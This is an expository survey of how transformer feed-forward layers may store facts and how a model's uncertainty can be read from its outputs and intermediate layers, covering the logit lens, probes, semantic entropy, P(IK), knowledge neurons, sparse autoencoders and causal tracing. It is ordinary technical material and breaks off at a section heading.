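# Factual knowledge in transformer feed-forward layers and the reading of uncertainty from intermediate layers

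## What a transformer computes and what it means to read its uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers with the same internal structure. If asked for the capital of Australia, such a model will usually answer Canberra, even with no document or search engine to consult. The answer must then come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

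Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, ask where in the weights a fact is stored and how the model retrieves it. Researchers on uncertainty ask when a user should trust the answer, since a model that lacks the fact tends to answer just as fluently. If particular layers do store facts, the state of the network just after those layers might show, before the model produces a word, whether retrieval worked.

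### From the question to the next token

A transformer given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examines the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors with 1,600 entries, and 48 layers after the lookup.

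Each layer consists of attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer. A head at the position of "is" gives a weight to every position up to and including its own, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the vector at "is". The feed-forward layer then applies the same function to each position's vector without access to the others. So information from the word "Australia" can reach the last position only through attention heads. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward layers, though. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) puts their share at two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and interprets the two matrices in each feed-forward layer as the keys and values of a memory.

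Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Both add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one position after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$. Leaving aside some rescaling steps,

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and $f^{(\ell)}$ the output of its feed-forward layer. Written out in full, any hidden state is the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Something a layer adds early on stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, which is why a trace of retrieval could in principle persist for many layers.

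This picture follows from the architecture alone. It shows which routes information can take, but not where any particular fact is stored. Elhage and colleagues worked out their detailed results on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and they wrote that they had had much less success understanding feed-forward layers.

After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$ (the "unembedding") turns the final hidden state at "is" into one score, called a logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. "Canberra" might get 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.1, with the rest going to tokens like "a" or "located" that would lead to a different kind of sentence. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

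### Two ways to read a middle layer

Hidden states after earlier layers have the same length as the final one, so a researcher can multiply them by the output matrix too. This method, called the logit lens, computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{(\ell)})$ for an intermediate layer $\ell$ to show which tokens get the highest probability there. In the Australian prompt, the top token might be "the" after layer 10, "Sydney" after layer 25 and "Canberra" from layer 32 onwards.

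nostalgebraist ran it on GPT-2 with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. In the earliest layers the top tokens were often nonsense. Further up came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, often close to the final distribution long before the end of the stack. Where the abstract has "an autoregressive language model", the lens completed "aut" as "autoreceptor" before the later layers settled on the right word. Why should this work at all? The post offers two reasons. Each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy for all layers to keep the same coordinate system, and a standard training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither is a guarantee. A network that rotated its vectors at every layer could compute exactly the same answers, and the lens would return gibberish.

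The lens can miss information that the model uses. In one of the post's examples, the prompt repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word near the top only in the very last layers. The earlier hidden states must have contained the information, perhaps at other positions, in a form that the output matrix does not pick up. The lens's failure to show a fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact is absent. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) similarly notes that the direct readout can be a poor proxy for the final prediction. Newer lenses insert a correction before the output matrix, and in some the correction is trained. The J-lens, as described in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), uses a matrix $J_\ell$ that records how a small change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ alters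 the final-layer states at that position and later ones, averaged over many texts.

A probe reads a model's hidden states without using the vocabulary. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. To probe for correctness, one could record the hidden state at the last token of each of ten thousand trivia questions, note whether the model went on to answer correctly, and fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the hidden state. A probe can detect properties that no single token names, but it needs labelled examples, and it will use any feature that separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the questions it gets right are mostly about famous countries, a probe could appear to detect knowledge when it is detecting fame.

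### Uncertainty at the output

The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is the probability it assigns to its answer, which can be read from the output without access to the intermediate layers. If "Canberra" has probability 0.95, the model is more certain than if it has 0.4. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

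That product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35, even though each token was fairly certain. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this works fairly well but has little theory behind it, and that it in effect assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones.

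Differences in wording are a bigger problem. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the same total probability, so each can get a modest share even when the model is certain of the city. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Their large models gave reliable token probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options and the model only had to name a letter. The researchers would not have expected reliable probabilities without the list.

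Kuhn and colleagues got round the problem by measuring spread over meanings, a quantity they call semantic entropy. The method samples a number of answers to the same question and sorts them into clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a small separate language model makes that judgement. (Against 300 hand-labelled cases it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on the reading-comprehension set CoQA.) The probability $p(c \mid x)$ of a meaning $c$, given the question $x$, is the sum over all the answers in its cluster, and the semantic entropy is

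$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the probability falls on one meaning and grows as the probability spreads across meanings. In the paper's worked example, the question is what the capital of France is. If the answers are "Paris" at 0.5, "Rome" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, each has a different meaning, so the ordinary and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94 because it counts the two phrasings as different answers. Merging them gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and lowers the semantic entropy to 0.33.

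The clustering can go wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a question about the launch of a television service that some samples answered with "1998" and others with "1 October 1998". The algorithm counted these as different meanings and flagged a good answer. A more basic limit is that semantic entropy only measures disagreement among samples. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that has learned from bad data that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so every time, and its semantic entropy will be near zero.

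### Confidence and P(IK)

The Sydney case is one reason to distinguish uncertainty from confidence, two words that much of the literature uses interchangeably. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictive state, which has no correct value to compare it with. Confidence is the model's estimate that its answer is right, and that estimate can be wrong. Low uncertainty usually goes with high confidence, but a model can have either without the other. In the Sydney case, the spread is small and the answer is false. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example of the reverse, in which a model is asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100. If it picks integers at random, its answers will be spread over the whole range and still be right about three times in four.

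A model can have confidence in a particular answer or in its ability to answer a question. For the second kind, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", where "know" means only that the model will answer the question correctly when it samples an answer in the ordinary way. They estimated the true probability by sampling 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with "I don't know". They then added a small output unit that reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, and trained it to predict the label. The unit resembles a probe, but they trained the entire model along with it, so the hidden states could also change to make the prediction easier.

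P(IK) also depends on the prompt as well as the weights. A 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article before the question. Kadavath and colleagues worried that the predictor might be learning how hard questions are in general. They compared two models of similar ability but different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the advantage was modest, and general difficulty could still explain much of what the predictor learns.

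### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. To measure this, Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins of equal size and average the gap between each bin's mean score and its success rate.

The other desirable property is ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, only the 0.4 and the 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Farquhar and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.790 for semantic entropy and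 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences, across 30 combinations of task and model. The difference gives some idea of how much the wording problem lowers AUROC.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores, to 0.45, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, leaves it at 0.83. But the average score falls from 0.58, which was close to the 60% of answers that are correct, to 0.29, so the scores are now badly underconfident. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between score and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), worsens from 0.16 to 0.28. A constant score of 0.5 would give 0.25. Conversely, a score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated on this set but has an AUROC of 0.5.

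A predictor can rank questions well and still give inaccurate probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, it ranked the arithmetic questions better than the trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.864, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.194 against 0.151. Training on arithmetic as well lowered the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042 but raised the AUROC only to 0.987. On new tasks, the predicted probabilities were mostly too low. This matters if a system tells users it is "70% sure", but may not matter if it only refuses the riskiest tenth of questions, because that requires only a ranking.

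### The inference in three claims

Sampling answers works, but reading uncertainty from inside the network has two advantages. It takes less computation, since a probe needs one pass while semantic entropy needs several complete answers per question. It also uses the hidden state, which determines the token probabilities but cannot be recovered from them. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. They also caution that a given reader can be unable to use information that is present.

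The more specific argument for reading the middle layers starts from storage and runs through three claims:

1. The weights of the feed-forward layers at certain depths hold the model's facts.
2. From those layers on, the hidden states show whether retrieval succeeded.
3. A reader at that point can therefore tell whether the model knows the answer.

Each of the three claims can fail while the other two hold, although the word "therefore" presents them as a chain. Facts might be spread over attention heads and over all depths, contrary to the first claim, and a probe could still detect differences in the hidden states between success and failure. So a probe's high AUROC is no evidence about where facts are stored. Locating them takes experiments on the network itself, such as causal tracing, in which researchers damage the input and restore one internal state at a time to see which ones bring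 back the right answer.

The second claim fails if a feed-forward layer adds a similar vector whether it retrieves the right city or only a plausible one. A probe might still predict correctness by detecting that the question is about a well-known country, but it would then be measuring the question's difficulty, not retrieval.

The first two claims could be true without the third. Retrieval may leave a clear trace, but a probe trained to detect it on trivia may miss it on other kinds of questions. Or the trace may be easy to read but show only that the layer found something, not that what it found is correct. A model that has stored Sydney as the capital of Australia will retrieve that wrong answer without difficulty.

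## How a feed-forward layer works as a key-value memory

The idea that feed-forward layers hold a model's facts began with the form of their equation. In the classic transformer, each of these layers has two weight matrices, $K$ and $V$, with a simple function $f$ between them. For an input vector $x$ with $d$ entries, Geva and colleagues write the layer, without its bias terms, as

$$FF(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V.$$

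Both matrices have $d_m$ rows of length $d$. Row $i$ of $K$ is the key $k_i$, and row $i$ of $V$ is the value $v_i$. Multiplying out row by row gives

$$FF(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i\,v_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad m_i = f(x\cdot k_i).$$

The layer takes the dot product of $x$ with each key, applies a function $f$ to get a coefficient $m_i$, and sums the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. Each key and its value form one neuron. The simplest choice for $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

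### A layer with three neurons

Take $d=2$, three neurons, ReLU and the input $x=(2,1)$.

| Neuron | Key | Dot product with $x$ | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (5, 5) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) |

The output is $3\cdot(0,1) + 1\cdot(2,-1) = (2,2)$, which moves the residual stream from $(2,1)$ to $(4,3)$ if we ignore rescaling. Neuron 2 has the longest value but contributes nothing, because its key points away from $x$. A key doesn't have to resemble its value. In principle, a key could match a hidden state that represents "Australia" and "capital", and its value could raise the score of "Canberra".

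The neural memory that Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2015 differs only in using softmax for $f$. In the example, softmax would give coefficients of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117 and an output of about $(0.31, 0.83)$. These coefficients always sum to one, so increasing one reduces the total of the others. Attention heads also use softmax, but they compute their keys and values from the input text, while a feed-forward layer's keys and values stay fixed after training.

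The difference matters most when no key matches the input. For $x=(-1,-2)$, the three dot products are −3, −1 and −2. The ReLU layer adds nothing, whereas the softmax memory still returns a mixture, with a weight of 0.67 on the second value. Real layers have hundreds of active neurons for almost any input, so a missing fact usually won't produce a zero output, as it would in this toy example.

Most current models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which adds a third matrix $G$ with one row $g_i$ per neuron. In the form that Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, give for it,

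$$FF(x) = \big[(xG^\top)\odot \mathrm{Swish}(xK^\top)\big]\,V,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smoothed ReLU. The coefficient is now $m_i=(x\cdot g_i)\,\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot k_i)$. The output is still a weighted sum of values, so the memory reading survives, but a coefficient can now be strongly negative. If neuron 1 had $g_1=(1,-3)$, its coefficient for $x=(2,1)$ would be about −2.86, and the layer would subtract the value instead of adding it.

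The two-thirds share of parameters also follows from these shapes. The classic design sets $d_m=4d$, so $K$ and $V$ have $4d^2$ entries each, or $8d^2$ together. Attention has another $4d^2$, from four $d\times d$ matrices for its queries, keys, values and output. Feed-forward layers therefore have $8d^2$ of the $12d^2$ parameters in each layer of the stack. Their share of the whole model is smaller because the vocabulary vectors also count. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, which has 16 layers and $d=1{,}024$, feed-forward weights make up about 134 million of 247 million parameters, or 54%. A gated layer with three matrices would need $12d^2$ parameters at the same width, or $8d^2$ if $d_m$ is reduced to $8d/3$. These parameters give feed-forward layers room for facts, but their number is not evidence that the facts are stored there.

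### What trained keys match

The equation holds for any weights, including random ones. To find out whether trained keys and values mean anything, Geva and colleagues took a model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia, and sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each of its 16 layers. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence (the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern shallow if it was something like a repeated word, and semantic if it was a shared topic.

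The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes, depending on the layer. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. One key in layer 1 responded to prefixes that ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key matched text that breaks off in the middle of a time range ("between 3 pm and 7") and another matched text about television shows. In a separate test on 1,600 keys, Geva and colleagues deleted one token from each of a key's top 50 prefixes. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which is consistent with the students' labels.

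The top 25 prefixes, out of roughly a hundred million, show a key's strongest responses, and the key may behave differently on ordinary text. Only one annotator examined each key. The study also had no control group of random vectors, which might well show patterns too, because similar texts have similar hidden states and therefore similar dot products with any given vector.

### What the values add

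Geva and colleagues read each value by multiplying it by the output matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. They compared the value's top token with the word following the prefix that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but matched up to 3.5% of the time in higher layers. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time. That baseline is easy to beat because the vocabulary has about 268,000 tokens, most of them rare. Comparing each value's top token with the word that followed another key's prefix would have been a harder test.

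Some neurons were much more predictive. One value in layer 16 favoured "line", which was the next word in 84% of the matching key's top 50 prefixes. One of those prefixes ended in "one ship of the". Another value favoured "part" after phrases like "owing in large".

These are stock phrases, and television is a topic, but most of the patterns are not facts. A neuron that stored the capital of Australia would need a key that matches both the country and the relation, and a value that raises the probability of "Canberra". Geva and colleagues did not test the model on factual questions, so their experiments do not show whether it has such neurons.

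A layer usually combines many memories rather than looking up one. On 4,000 prefixes from held-out text, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active at once, or roughly 400 to 2,000. At every layer, the top token of the summed output differed from the top token of every individual value in at least about 68% of cases. To see how this can happen, suppose one value gives "Sydney" a score of 3 and "Canberra" 2, while another gives "Vienna" 3 and "Canberra" 2. "Canberra" has the highest total, 4, although neither value ranks it first. When the output's top token did match that of a value, the case tended to be easy, and 60% of the time the target was a common word such as "the" or "of".

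Something similar happens when the layer's output is added to the residual stream. In most cases the stream's top token stayed the same, even though the layer's own top token was usually different. When the stream's top token did change, it seldom changed to the layer's top token. More often the new top token was a compromise that had ranked first in neither. If a layer does retrieve a fact, the retrieval contributes one of hundreds of terms to a sum that only adjusts an existing prediction.

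### Values as concepts

Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer might work by vetoing the current top token. The follow-up paper, by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, came to nearly the opposite view. It treats each weighted value $m_i v_i$ as a separate update. If $e_w$ is the row of the output matrix for token $w$, adding the update multiplies the token's probability, before normalisation, by

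$$\exp(m_i\; e_w\cdot v_i).$$

The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so a value ranks the whole vocabulary in the same order for every text. The coefficient sets how much that ranking contributes for a given text.

Annotators examined the 30 top-ranked tokens for each of 280 values from the WikiText model and a 12-layer GPT-2, looking for concepts shared by at least four of the tokens. The top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" for one GPT-2 value, and "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds" for another. Such concepts covered 55.1% of the top tokens in the WikiText model and 37% in GPT-2. Random vectors with the same mean and spread, used this time as a control, reached 22.7% and 16%. The trained values clearly have more structure, but about two-fifths of the coverage would appear without training. Whole layer outputs were harder to interpret than single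 values. Concepts covered 19.7% of their top tokens in the WikiText model and 11.8% in GPT-2, excluding stopwords and punctuation.

The evidence for promotion comes from the ten largest updates in each layer. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a token rose to first place and stayed there, those updates gave it an average score of 1.3, and the highest single score averaged 8.5. When a token lost first place, the average was 0.1, with positive and negative scores nearly cancelling. It lost its place because other tokens rose, not because the layer pushed it down. In the last few layers, however, some updates did push strongly against the leading token.

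"Drinks" is much broader than a fact, but broad concepts could combine to produce a fact. If one value raised the scores of all capital cities and another raised the scores of everything Australian, Canberra would get both increases, even though no single neuron stored the fact that it is Australia's capital.

Geva and colleagues also showed that the values causally affect the model's output. They picked ten values in GPT-2 that promoted words like "safe" and "thank" and held their coefficients at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

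Another experiment in the 2022 paper comes close to reading the model's confidence. The ten largest updates at a layer predicted whether the top token had already settled. A rule that used them to stop the WikiText model early gave the same token as the full model 94.1% of the time and skipped a fifth of the layers. Logistic regression on the hidden state did about as well, matching the full model 94.4% of the time and skipping 18.8% of the layers. Both methods predict whether the top token will change in later layers, not whether it is correct.

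### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They used BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. Their data covered 27,738 facts such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), each in several phrasings with the answer left blank. For every neuron they computed an attribution score

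$$\mathrm{Attr}(i)=\bar m_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar m_i)}{\partial m_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\bar m_i$ is the neuron's ordinary coefficient and $P(m)$ is the probability of the right answer if the coefficient were $m$ instead. They kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the prompt's maximum and did so for most phrasings of the fact. On average 4.13 neurons per fact remained, most of them in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons", and two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. The small number per fact is partly a product of the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

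Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31.17%. For neurons chosen only for their large coefficients, the same interventions changed the probability by −1.47% and −1.27%. These percentages are relative, so zeroing the knowledge neurons would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the right answer may well remain the most probable.

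The suppression result is also less surprising than it looks, because the search already selects neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability. The formula integrates a derivative, so as written it equals $P(\bar m_i)-P(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero.

Dai and colleagues found better evidence in sentences they collected from the web. The neurons' average coefficient was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the (blanked-out) answer, 0.019 on sentences selected only for mentioning the subject, and −0.018 on random ones. For the Irish example, the coefficients were highest in sentences that call Dublin the capital and lowest in ones that only recommend a visit. At least some of these neurons seem to respond to the relation as well as to the names. Dai and colleagues also edited facts by changing the neurons' values, an approach that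 later work developed much further.

### Do such neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun. The search found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Setting the plural neuron to zero made words like "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely, although the search had used none of these words. It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" has no grammatical number but often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than the agreement rule.

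The effects were also too weak to change many answers. Suppressing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another group's tests, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows a fact to still get it right when the question uses synonyms or is inverted, so a model that knows the capital of Canada should also know which country Ottawa is the capital of. By that standard, a neuron that makes "Ottawa" more likely after certain phrases doesn't store knowledge. Reading a model's confidence is less demanding, since it would be enough for the answer to depend on identifiable weights that produce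 a detectable signal when they respond. The grammar result doesn't count against that, because a search for neurons that promote a token will find them whether the reason is grammatical or factual. The weak effects are a bigger problem. If suppressing the neurons rarely changes the answer, most of what determines it must lie elsewhere.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, cite this criticism without disputing it and revise the thesis. They searched for knowledge neurons separately for each phrasing of a fact and counted how many recurred in more than one phrasing. In Meta's LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below the researchers' consistency threshold under all three search methods, compared with 42% in GPT-2. Even for the facts above the threshold in LLaMA3-8b, on average fewer than a fifth of the neurons recurred. Dai and colleagues could not have noticed this, because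 their procedure discards neurons that don't recur.

Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact. This had almost no effect on the other phrasings (a score of 0.04, against 0.30 for consistent facts). Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled LLaMA3-8b's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the neurons are tied to the question's wording, and that attention heads select which neurons respond. If so, the feed-forward layers still store something, but a method for reading uncertainty couldn't monitor a fixed handful of neurons per fact.

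In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) raises a more radical objection, based on applying the attribution method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The same few neurons came up for nearly every fact, some of them in 16 to 19 of 20 prompts. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh thinks these are general-purpose neurons that make words like "the" more likely, and that the facts arrive through attention. In BERT, by contrast, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. But Balogh tested only 20 prompts on one layer of one small model, and leaves open whether the explanation applies to BERT. The rise in probability is also puzzling, because under the formula a high score means that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability. Either zeroing 20 neurons at once has quite different effects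 from zeroing one, or Balogh ranked the neurons differently.

The best recent evidence for single neurons concerns people and places instead of facts about them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond consistently to one entity across differently worded prompts. For 99% of 200 popular entities, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers, much earlier than the layers where Dai and colleagues found theirs. Multiplying the coefficient of the Obama neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level on the researchers' scale, but left recall about Trump at 99.6%. They found a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

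They also tried the reverse by replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average hidden state of many entities, and activating one entity's neuron. For questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct first token was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. Misspellings, acronyms and foreign forms of a name mostly led to the same neuron. This partly answers the complaint about token patterns, at least for names.

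These results call for caution because multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's contribution, which is a harsher intervention than removing it. Yona and colleagues also tuned the activation strength for each entity, and the effects were weaker in the other six models. A neuron that identifies Obama gives access to the model's information about him, but it doesn't contain his birthplace or his wife's name, which the model must still get from somewhere else.

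### Neurons against sparse autoencoder features

The single neuron might also be the wrong unit of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For this reason, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An autoencoder has the same form as a feed-forward layer, with detectors, coefficients and vectors to add. Researchers hope that each of its features responds to fewer unrelated things than the model's own neurons do.

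Ye and colleagues tested this in October 2025 by scoring both with SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for autoencoder features. They also scored a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token, and a model with random weights. The results below are for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with gated feed-forward layers.

| Measure | Autoencoder | All neurons | Ten most active | Random weights |
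|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a short description | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Detecting known properties in new text | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Separating correlated properties | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Splitting one concept over many features (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Share of the output's variance reproduced | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

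In the description test, a language model summarises what a feature responds to, then uses the summary to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The neurons scored within 0.07 of the autoencoder. They were slightly worse at detecting properties, better at keeping a concept in a single feature, and clearly worse at separating correlated properties such as gender and profession, which no method did well. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders offer very limited advantages over the neurons already in the model.

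A model with random weights, which has learned nothing, scored 0.679 on descriptions. The trained neurons scored only 0.03 higher and the autoencoder 0.10 higher, which makes that conclusion less favourable to both. The scores evidently reflect partly regularities in the text and not only what the model has learned.

In a blind check, one of the researchers looked at ten texts for each of 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features, and saw a clear pattern in 14 neurons and 15 features. Geva and colleagues' annotators had found a pattern for every key, but they needed only three of 25 prefixes to match.

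Methods with similar scores can find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' values with the features of a transcoder, a related network trained to imitate the whole feed-forward layer. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a close match among the transcoder's features, and 41% had nothing similar. Either the transcoder breaks the neurons' mixed responses into simpler parts, or it produces features that the model doesn't use, and the comparison doesn't show which.

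Keeping only the ten most active neurons almost closes the gap in the description test (0.772 against 0.782), but those ten reproduce only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. The rest comes from thousands of less active neurons, whose responses are harder to describe.

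## How a fact is recalled during a forward pass

A forward pass is the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction of the next token. To name Obama's birthplace, a model has to retrieve it from its weights during this pass and bring it to the position where it produces the answer. Researchers trace that route by damaging, blocking or restoring one part of the computation and measuring how the probability of the right answer changes.

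### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the method that most later studies start from. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal states.
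2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the vectors themselves, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved state, at one position and one layer. Everything after that point runs on without further interference.

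If the right answer has probability $P$ in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ after the researchers restore state $h$, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

In a hypothetical case where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 normally, 0.10 with noise added, and 0.35 with noise but one state restored, the total effect would be 0.50 and the indirect effect 0.25. Restoring that one state would recover half of the probability lost to the noise.

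Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. The states with large effects fell into two groups. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model predicts its answer from that position. The other, in the middle layers at the last subject token, was a new discovery. Attention heads cannot use later tokens, so this token ("Needle" in the example) is the first position where the model has the whole name.

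A hidden state is a running sum of component outputs, so its effect doesn't show which components were responsible. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of single components at the last subject token, feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

They also restored hidden states while holding the feed-forward layers at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring states from the lowest layers then lost its effect, so a clean representation of the name was not enough without the feed-forward layers above it. Restoring states from higher layers worked almost as well as before, presumably because those states already contained what the feed-forward layers add. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs did not produce this pattern.

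"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesizes that the middle feed-forward layers take in the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the last token. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle layers could store any fact, and tests this by rewriting facts in the weights of a single layer.

### From the subject to the answer

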